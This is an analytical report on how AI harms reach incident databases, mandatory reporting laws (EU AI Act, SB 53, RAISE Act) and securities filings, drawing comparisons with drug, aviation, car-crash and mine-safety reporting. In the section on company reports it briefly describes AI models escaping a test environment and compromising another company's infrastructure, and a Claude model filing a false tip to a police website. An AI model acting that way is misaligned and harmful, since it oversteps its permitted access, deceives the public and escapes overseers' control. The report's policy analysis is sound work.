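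### Why slow harms rarely become entries

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children from the three databases, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. The researchers recorded one main type of harm to the individual child in each incident where the reports allowed it. The most common was sexualisation, such as a fake nude image of a classmate, with 316 incidents. Sexual exploitation accounted for 131, and addiction or compulsive use for 79.

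These figures do not show that fake images harm four times as many children as compulsive use does. A fake image has a victim, a date and often a police investigation, but when a child gradually gives up friends for a chatbot, there is no clear date to record, and the parents may put the change down to adolescence. Jiao and colleagues likewise note that dependence and subtle persuasion build up in private and seldom produce a reportable event. They add that children's own accounts reached their collection only through journalists, lawsuits, regulators or companies.

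Jiao and colleagues also classified what had gone wrong, and counted 779 failures in how organisations deployed, governed or supervised a system, compared with 196 technical faults. In one of the technical faults, at a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. The software's mistake was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Two coders agreed only moderately on these classifications, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the broad pattern.

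The databases' definitions also make them less likely to record slow harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC requires it to be "sudden". A gradual loss of critical thinking, which would take months or years to measure, does not fit these definitions. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational and easily understood harms such as deepfakes are over-reported, while people who secretly use AI at work or in their studies have good reason not to report it. Malicious use was a cause in 198 of the 499 incidents, more than any other cause.

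A slow harm can still enter a database if someone turns it into an event by filing a lawsuit, issuing a warning or publishing a study. The OECD's monitor picks up many such stories, but researchers often discard them to get cleaner counts. Li and colleagues left the monitor out, partly because its definition of an incident was too broad for their purposes. Mengesha and colleagues removed the general stories from their search for cases of self-harm. Both choices make sense for counting separate events, but they remove many entries that describe a pattern affecting large numbers of people.

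### Selection on visibility

All of these collections over-represent visible harms. Even Johnson and colleagues, who included failed campaigns, could not include harms that nobody had campaigned against. They also favoured cases with enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline, and they stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes. Their 24 successes out of 40 cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed.

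Suppose 1,000 systems are doing serious harm. 100 of them become publicly known, and their owners withdraw 60 of those. A researcher who collects public cases will find a withdrawal rate of 60%. The true rate for all 1,000 could be as low as 6%, if the owners keep all 900 hidden systems, or as high as 96%, if they quietly withdraw every one. Studying the 100 public cases more closely would not narrow that range.

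The true rate is probably closer to the bottom of the range, because an organisation under no pressure has less reason to act. But some harmful systems may be withdrawn without publicity, like the credit-scoring model in Mengesha and colleagues' hypothetical example.

Comparisons within the public cases are still useful. Johnson and colleagues compared criticism that went viral with criticism that few people saw, and the difference they found is plausible, but they could not compare either with harms that drew no criticism. The studies are also not fully independent. Johnson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for campaigns, and Jiao and colleagues used all three databases, so the studies may agree partly because they drew on the same news stories.

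### Ways to measure hidden harm

To find out how often hidden harm goes uncorrected, researchers need to identify harmful systems without relying on publicity. They could draw systems at random from a complete list, audit each one, and check whether the harmful ones had ever been in the news or prompted a correction.

If an audit of 100 systems found that 20 were making serious mistakes, the share among all systems on the list would be about 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. If only two of those 20 had received critical coverage, the best estimate would be that the press finds one harmful system in ten. With so few cases, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A useful study would have to be much larger, and auditing even one system can take months.

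Few places keep a list of the automated decision systems in use. Redden and colleagues mention public registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York, but most of the governments they studied had none. A register of government systems would also leave out the systems that private employers and lenders use.

Auditors need access to the systems as well. Jordanian officials refused to release the poverty indicators that Takaful uses. Johnson and colleagues describe two projects that avoided such obstacles by working with the people affected. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change the patients' care. In Spain, a non-profit organisation telephoned women after an algorithm had assessed their risk of further domestic violence and helped determine how much police protection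 they received. The participants had agreed to take part and were not a random sample, but the researchers could find them without waiting for a scandal.

Surveys can reach people who never complained. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, along with data from the companies that run the systems, for harms too diffuse or too private to produce individual reports. The wording of the questions would matter a lot, because few people know whether an algorithm has treated them unfairly, but most can say whether a benefit payment stopped, how long it took to get it back and whether they appealed. Researchers who drew their sample from an agency's files could compare the answers with its records. A survey of rejected job applicants would be much less informative, because they do not know why they were rejected.

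Complaints outnumber news stories and often come earlier. They are biased too, since people who wrongly receive money seldom complain, as Prendergast's model assumes. But researchers can combine complaints with a random audit to estimate how much harm appears in neither. Suppose an audit of a benefits system finds 50 people who wrongly lost money, five of whom had complained. That suggests that one victim in ten complains. If the agency has received 400 justified complaints in all, about 4,000 people have wrongly lost money, and about 3,600 of them have not complained.

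Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many people a system harmed, based on the overlap between those who complained and those found by an audit. It works only if the audit is no more likely to pick people who complained than people who did not. Two incident databases would not meet the equivalent condition because they draw on the same newspapers. Their large overlap would lead the method to underestimate how many incidents are missing from both.

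For some harms, the company that runs the system has the only good data. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so this would be almost 1.3 million people a week. The figure measures distress among users, not whether ChatGPT made it better or worse, but no database built from news stories could have recorded nearly that many cases. OpenAI also decided what to publish, so Mengesha and colleagues had to work partly from graphs and relative percentages and had no data on the older models. As of May 2026, there was no comparable figure for Google's Gemini.

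## What mandatory incident reporting captures

A law can require organisations to report harm that never reaches the news. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws for AI. By early December 2026, none of the authorities that receive the reports appeared to have published how many they had received, so the best evidence on how reporting works comes from older schemes for medicines, aircraft and cars.

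### Who must report, and what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 73, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). High-risk is a legal category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding benefit claims. The provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it.

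Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that EU legislators did not change this definition when they amended the Act in July 2026.

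Article 55 requires the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports. On 4 November 2025, the Commission issued a reporting form, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

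California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
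- a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version would have set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
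| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services | New York Department of Financial Services |
| In force | In practice, from December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

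### When Article 73 starts to apply

Sources differ on whether Article 73 is already in force. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

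The difference comes from the July amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, so it kept the general starting date, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also gives as 2 August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains Article 6, the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, Article 73 has no systems to cover, so the central bank is probably right about the practical effect. The National Law Review notes that the amendments did not delay Article 55.

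Many existing systems will stay outside Article 73 for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a 2027 hiring filter indefinitely, and the supplier would never have to report bias in it. This would hold even if the supplier sold new copies of the same model. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

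The authorities are not ready either. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025 but published a draft that September. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvia's central bank still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that reflects the July amendments. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the Act, according to the trade news site Forkast.

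### A death, a hiring filter and small benefit cuts

Software that ranks emergency calls is high-risk under the EU AI Act. If it puts a man with chest pain too low in the queue and he dies before an ambulance arrives, its provider will have to report the death within 10 days of learning of it, once Article 73 of the Act applies. Deaths that the software causes indirectly also count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, after which a doctor misses the illness.

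Many other deaths fall outside Article 73. It does not cover cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws, so a fatal self-driving car crash would not trigger it. For AI in medical devices, it requires reports only about breaches of fundamental rights, because device makers already report deaths under another law. Companion chatbots are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The maker of the underlying model might have to report a teenager's suicide under Article 55, but only if the model was powerful enough and had contributed to the death.

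The European Commission gives a biased hiring filter as an example of an incident that providers must report, along with a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The provider would have 15 days to report the filter, or two if the same unlawful practice was harming people in at least three member states. An employer that identified the problem would have to tell the provider, within 24 hours as the Commission interprets the law. The authority that received the report would then have to inform the national bodies that enforce equality law, which could act even if the press never heard about the problem.

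The small benefit cuts are much harder to classify. In the invented example of 40,000 people who each wrongly lose 30 euros a month, nobody dies and no single loss is large. The Commission's draft would require a report on a breach of rights only if the breach "significantly" interferes with those rights "on a large scale". Cuts affecting 40,000 people are clearly large in scale, but a government could argue that losing 30 euros a month is not a significant interference. The cuts might also count as serious harm to property, since the draft takes account of a harm's scale and monetary value, but its detailed tests concern damaged objects, such as whether an owner can still use them.

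A benefits agency might also avoid the reporting rules altogether. The Act covers only software that "infers" how to produce its results, so a system that follows fixed rules written by officials probably falls outside it. Robodebt averaged people's earnings, which is simple arithmetic. The draft also excludes harm caused by unexpected errors by the system's users. If an EU agency dropped a payroll check, as HMRC did, its supplier could argue that the agency had caused the harm.

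| Harm | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after an emergency call | Yes, by the provider | Only if a very powerful general-purpose model contributed | Only after theft, loss of control or a catastrophe |
| Biased hiring filter | Yes, by the supplier, if the bias is large in scale | Only if such a model contributed | No |
| Thousands of small benefit cuts | Unclear | Only if such a model contributed, and then unclear | No |

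None of these laws guarantees that the public will see an incident report. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should eventually have a complete record, but it has no duty to publish that record. California will publish an annual summary of anonymised totals from 2027. The European Union amendments require the AI Office to publish its decisions when it finds that a company under its supervision has broken the rules or when it makes the company's commitments binding. The public may learn about an incident from these decisions, though perhaps years later and only if the office took formal action.

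### Noticing the pattern

The 15-day limit in Article 73 starts when the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of an incident. People usually notice a death, but even the employer using a biased filter may not notice the bias.

Suppose a hiring filter passes 10% of men and 7% of equally qualified women. At an employer with 200 applicants of each sex, it passes 20 men and 14 women. With an unbiased filter, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. If the filter's supplier combined the results of five such employers, it would see 100 men and 70 women pass, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in 60. The supplier can therefore detect the bias more easily than any single employer can, but only if the employers send it their results and someone has recorded each applicant's sex.

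The July amendments make such checks easier by allowing more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. But organisations that use a high-risk system are only permitted to look, and the law expressly does not oblige them to. Since finding bias can trigger a duty to report it, some may prefer not to look. The Act partly counters this incentive by requiring providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plans, and how much bias the monitoring reveals will depend largely on whether the Commission asks for results by sex and ethnicity.

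Once a provider knows of an incident, it must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. This rule does not help if the provider replaced the system before anyone noticed a pattern.

### Most drug reactions go unreported

Doctors have reported suspected side effects to national drug agencies since the 1960s. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

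Much of this reporting was voluntary, and a legal duty with penalties might produce more reports. But drug companies are already legally required to pass on reports of side effects, and they can pass on only what doctors and patients tell them. AI suppliers will similarly depend on what employers and government agencies tell them.

In *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals' attitudes. Many professionals believed that only severe reactions needed reporting, put the task off, or held back because they merely suspected the drug was the cause. A caseworker who sees an odd fraud flag could fail to report it for the same reasons. But in a randomised trial in northern Portugal, Figueiras and colleagues (2006) found that educating doctors about side effects raised their reporting about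 tenfold.

A reporting scheme can work with few reports if the harm is rare and distinctive, because even a handful will stand out. It works much less well when a drug increases the risk of a common illness. The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Heart attacks are common in older patients, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Rejections are also common among job applicants, so a woman who is turned down has little reason to suspect a biased filter that rejects women more often.

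### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within 10 days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

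The aviation reporting system has collected more than two million reports, so people are willing to use it. The total does not show how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows what share of them pilots report. Pilots also have a personal reason to take part because they are on the plane, whereas a mistake by a benefits system would not stop its manager's own pay.

Confidentiality in aviation also has limits. The confidential reporting scheme covers mistakes that did not end in an accident. When an aircraft crashes, public investigators examine the wreck and publish their findings.

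### Crash reports and the Cruise case

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Unlike the AI laws, this scheme lets the public see individual incidents, because NHTSA posts the data online.

The data are still difficult to interpret. They do not include the number of miles driven, so a company with many crashes may simply have many cars. Outsiders can calculate crash rates for the robotaxi company Waymo, but only because it chooses to publish its mileage. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may not hear of a crash until a customer complains. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their crash descriptions as confidential business information.

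The scheme's best-known failure followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the crash without explaining what it showed. Bad internet connections sometimes made the video hard to follow. The firm also found that Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the company for the crash.

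California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000 for filing a false report, about $2.1 million in total. That was a small sum for a company in which General Motors had invested billions, and losing the permits hurt it far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

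The duty to report did not by itself produce an honest account. Officials discovered the omission because there was a video and more than one agency was asking questions. If a benefits agency left half of the victims out of its report, there would be no video to reveal it. To detect the omission, a regulator would need access to the agency's files and enough staff to check a sample.

### What AI companies have reported

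In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. The title of an article by Hennis (2026), who writes for a training company, casts doubt even on this one: *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. One possible reason for doubt is that the Act does not apply to testing before models reach the market, when companies may see some of the most alarming behaviour.

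*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The questions suggest that earlier reports were incomplete, although regulators also ask questions to check what they already know.

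*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's own account, published in October, covered actions Claude took on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2026).

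None of the four duties clearly required a report about the tip. Nobody was hurt, and according to the public account, the model had not deceived Anthropic in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, since a company cannot report what it has not detected. The case still deserved attention, because a false tip about a murder could have led detectives to suspect an innocent person.

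### Confidentiality and publication

Confidentiality makes sense when a regulator needs people to admit mistakes that nobody else saw. It can also protect the public, since a detailed account of how thieves stole an AI model might help others steal one. That is one reason to exempt incident reports from public records law, as California does. The Cruise case shows how publicity can discourage candour, since the company was worried about headlines and left out the worst part of the incident.

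However, the success of the aviation scheme is weak evidence that confidentiality makes companies honest. Its reports come from individuals who fear for their licences, and they cover events in which nobody was hurt. Cruise omitted the dragging from its reports to officials as well as from its public account. An engineer who noticed a biased filter would be in a position more like a pilot's, and might well report it if the employer could not identify who had done so.

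Confidential reporting also means that only the regulator can act on what is reported. If the 2017 reports on Robodebt had been confidential, campaigners would have had less evidence, and victims would have had less reason to think their own debts were wrong. A confidential report on MiDAS's errors might have led the Michigan agency to change its software, but the people affected would not have learned from it that they should appeal.

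Regulators could apply different disclosure rules to different parts of a report. They could publish the name of the system, the organisation running it, the type of harm, the number of people affected and the organisation's response, while protecting victims, employees and security details. They could publish this information before an investigation ends. The US military names dead soldiers while the incidents are still under investigation, and people don't take the notices as verdicts on who was at fault.

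Publishing these basic facts would probably discourage some reports, especially where only the company knows of the harm. Penalties for concealment can offset this only if the company thinks someone may find out. Publication therefore works best for deaths and other harms that leave independent evidence. The case for promising confidentiality to the person who reports a mistake is stronger when only an insider could reveal it.

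### Near misses, complaints and totals

The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses, and SB 53 includes them only when a model deceives its developer. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, for example, every claimant the early payroll check cleared was a near miss. Counting these cases would have shown managers what to expect if they moved the check to the end.

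Deciding which near misses to count is difficult. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce a huge number of answers that could have hurt somebody. Sidhu and colleagues warn that monitoring software already generates more alerts than people can easily review, and a regulator with a small staff would soon have the same problem. The Commission gives a similar reason for its narrow reading of the duty to report breaches of rights. A near-miss rule would be more practical if it covered only a few defined events, such as a caseworker overturning a fraud flag or a model getting around a restriction on a live website.

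Reports by affected people would reveal harms that an organisation has missed or would rather not find. Anyone will be able to complain to an authority about a breach of the AI Act, and California must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Experience with medicines is encouraging. In 2005 Britain allowed patients across the country to use its scheme for reporting side effects, and they supplied about a fifth of the reports over the next two years.

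Unlike patients taking a drug, people often don't know when software has been used to assess them. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027. Even then, complaints will probably reveal more about benefit cuts than about hiring, because a rejected applicant cannot see how the screening software treated everyone else. An authority would also have to group complaints by system to spot a common fault.

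Aggregate statistics suit diffuse harm best because they do not depend on anyone recognising an incident. A benefits agency could report each month how many payments its software stopped, how many were later restored and how long that took. A supplier of hiring software could report how many men and women passed each filter. The regulator could investigate when a figure crossed a threshold, without having to decide whether one person's loss of 30 euros was serious.

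These totals can mislead if the agency chooses a measure because it is easy to count. A low number of successful appeals, for instance, would not rule out many errors that victims never noticed, so the agency would also have to check a random sample of decisions. From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. A rise in referrals would not necessarily mean more harm, because the chatbots could have become better at recognising when someone needed help.

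## What public disclosure rules have changed

Authorities don't publish most reports of AI incidents, but the risk disclosures that US securities law requires are public. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mention the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause.

### AI incidents and company filings

The researchers combined the three main incident databases, removed duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in those incidents. They could test only 1,901 of the incidents, because most involved no company that files with the SEC and the test needed one filing from before the incident and one from after it.

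A language model sorted each incident, and each passage about AI in the risk sections of the filings, into one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws. The researchers then checked whether the company had disclosed the incident's type of risk before the incident began, and whether it did so in its next filing.

Two incidents from November 2024 show how matching incidents to company filings works. In the first, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered that type of risk in its filings from before and after the incident. In the second, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but neither filing mentioned that type of harm.

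| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies never disclosed the type of risk behind half of the incidents. Filings covered 67% of the 796 system failures, which include false answers, breakdowns and security flaws. They covered only 2% of the 169 harms to social systems, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power.

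Disclosure has grown quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in company disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies seem to have followed a general trend after the release of ChatGPT rather than learned from their own mistakes. Companies began to disclose a type of risk on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these came within a year of such an incident at the same company. Disclosure of harms to social systems hardly grew, and companies have still left out 96% of those harms since 2024.

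Companies also rarely admitted harms, reporting only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts. Meta had warned investors about such security risks in January. Its next filing reworded the warning but added nothing about the stolen accounts.

### How reliable the matching is

A human coder checked the model's work on 100 incidents and 100 passages, with agreement scores of 0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two models also read 94 incidents that the filings supposedly covered, and each found that the filing described the harm in 89 of them. Almost half of those descriptions were very general, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed," so a stricter test would find less disclosure. All the models came from Anthropic,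 so they could share blind spots that a sample of 100 would miss.

The figure of 2% depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, filings missed 58% of harms to social systems rather than 98%. For example, a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to the news media. When the researchers counted any mention of harm from AI as a warning, filings still missed 33% of harms to social systems, compared with 20% of system failures.

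Allmendinger and colleagues also tested whether companies had disclosed a few common risks that happened to match their incidents. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 1,000 times. By chance, 29% of harms to social systems would have had prior disclosure, compared with the 1% they found.

The sample is narrow for its size. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and the sample does not include private companies such as OpenAI or harms that never made the news.

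### Why investors hear little about harm to others

Someone who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy may be able to sue and cost the company money, but a voter who is exposed to more disinformation usually has no claim against anyone. Allmendinger and colleagues think this explains the difference, although they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. Companies may also have lost money over some of the harms they didn't disclose.

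Whether a harm matters to investors also depends on the company's size. If a company with annual revenue of 100 billion euros wrongly took 30 euros a month from 40,000 customers, refunding a full year's deductions would cost it 0.014% of its revenue, which an investor could reasonably ignore. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. One possible reason is that no single incident was large enough to matter to a company of its size.

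The law is also more lenient toward silence than toward misleading statements. Private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce the duty to disclose. A company is more exposed to liability if it calls a risk hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors this way about the misuse of user data.

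One remedy, "double materiality", would make companies disclose serious effects on other people even if those effects cost the company nothing. European sustainability reporting uses this test, but none of its ten topics specifically concerns AI. Regulators could also make harm expensive enough for investors to notice. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

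### Mine-safety records

Investors can also improve safety when companies must show them the right figures. American mine operators have long reported injuries and violations to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes them online. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to repeat much of this information in their financial reports. According to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), these reports must include certain violations, orders, legal actions and deaths. The law firm Ogletree explains that owners must list each mine separately under its official number.

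*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. The records were already public, so the comparison isolates the effect of putting them where investors would look. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the requirement reduced citations for safety violations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. It also reduced productivity by 0.9%.

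Investors' reactions offer a possible explanation. Owners must file a separate notice with the SEC when inspectors issue an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the filings, by 1.4 percentage points at the median.

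Other research casts doubt on this explanation. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that the market did not react to coal companies' regular safety disclosures. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* compared two similar mining companies and found no significant difference in their returns. Investors may respond to an urgent notice but not to a table in a quarterly report. Managers might also improve safety because they expect investors to read the table, even if few do.

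The mines that faced the new rule were also not selected at random. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy, a publicly traded company. The explosion may have put more pressure on other listed mining companies than on private ones. Less honest reporting could explain the fall in injuries, but citations, which government inspectors issue, also fell.

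Woody objects in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the rule leaves out every mine whose owner is not registered with the SEC. The study covered 151 registered owners. Mine operators also do not have to disclose citations that inspectors issue to their independent contractors, a gap like the one in American casualty notices.

### Factory emissions

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a better-known example, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. Congress created it in 1986, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Every year, factories above a certain size must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each factory.

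The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later reported that the companies whose share prices had fallen most then cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. However, nobody had comparable figures from before the rule, and Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990. Factories also estimate their own releases, often without measuring them. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared these reports with readings from air monitors and found that some of the large reported reductions did not appear in the readings. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but the reported fall is a poor measure of how much.

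### Published errors in face analysis

Outsiders can also publish the figures themselves. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

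Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about 15 months after the original measurements and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not in the audit | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not in the audit | 22.5% |

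The three companies named in the first audit improved a great deal, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, made more errors than any of them in the second test. This suggests that publicity mattered. But nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's error rates in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. With only five companies, other differences between them could explain the results. The three named companies also knew which test critics would use, and could have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

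Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from identifying a suspect, so lower error rates on this test do not show that the police would arrest fewer innocent people.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must pay an independent auditor to check it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

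The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a filter passes 10% of men and 7% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the filter, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

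For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Outsiders can't tell how many employers broke the law, because one that posted nothing might have used no such tool, or decided that its tool fell outside the definition, which mainly covers software that outweighs every other factor in a decision. Two employers could use the same product and only one would have to publish an audit.

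*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search with a similar result. Hundreds of hours of searching had turned up 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the previous year's figures.

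Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. That could mean the software was fair, or that employers with bad results kept them private. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while published evidence of bias could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the law is "less risky".

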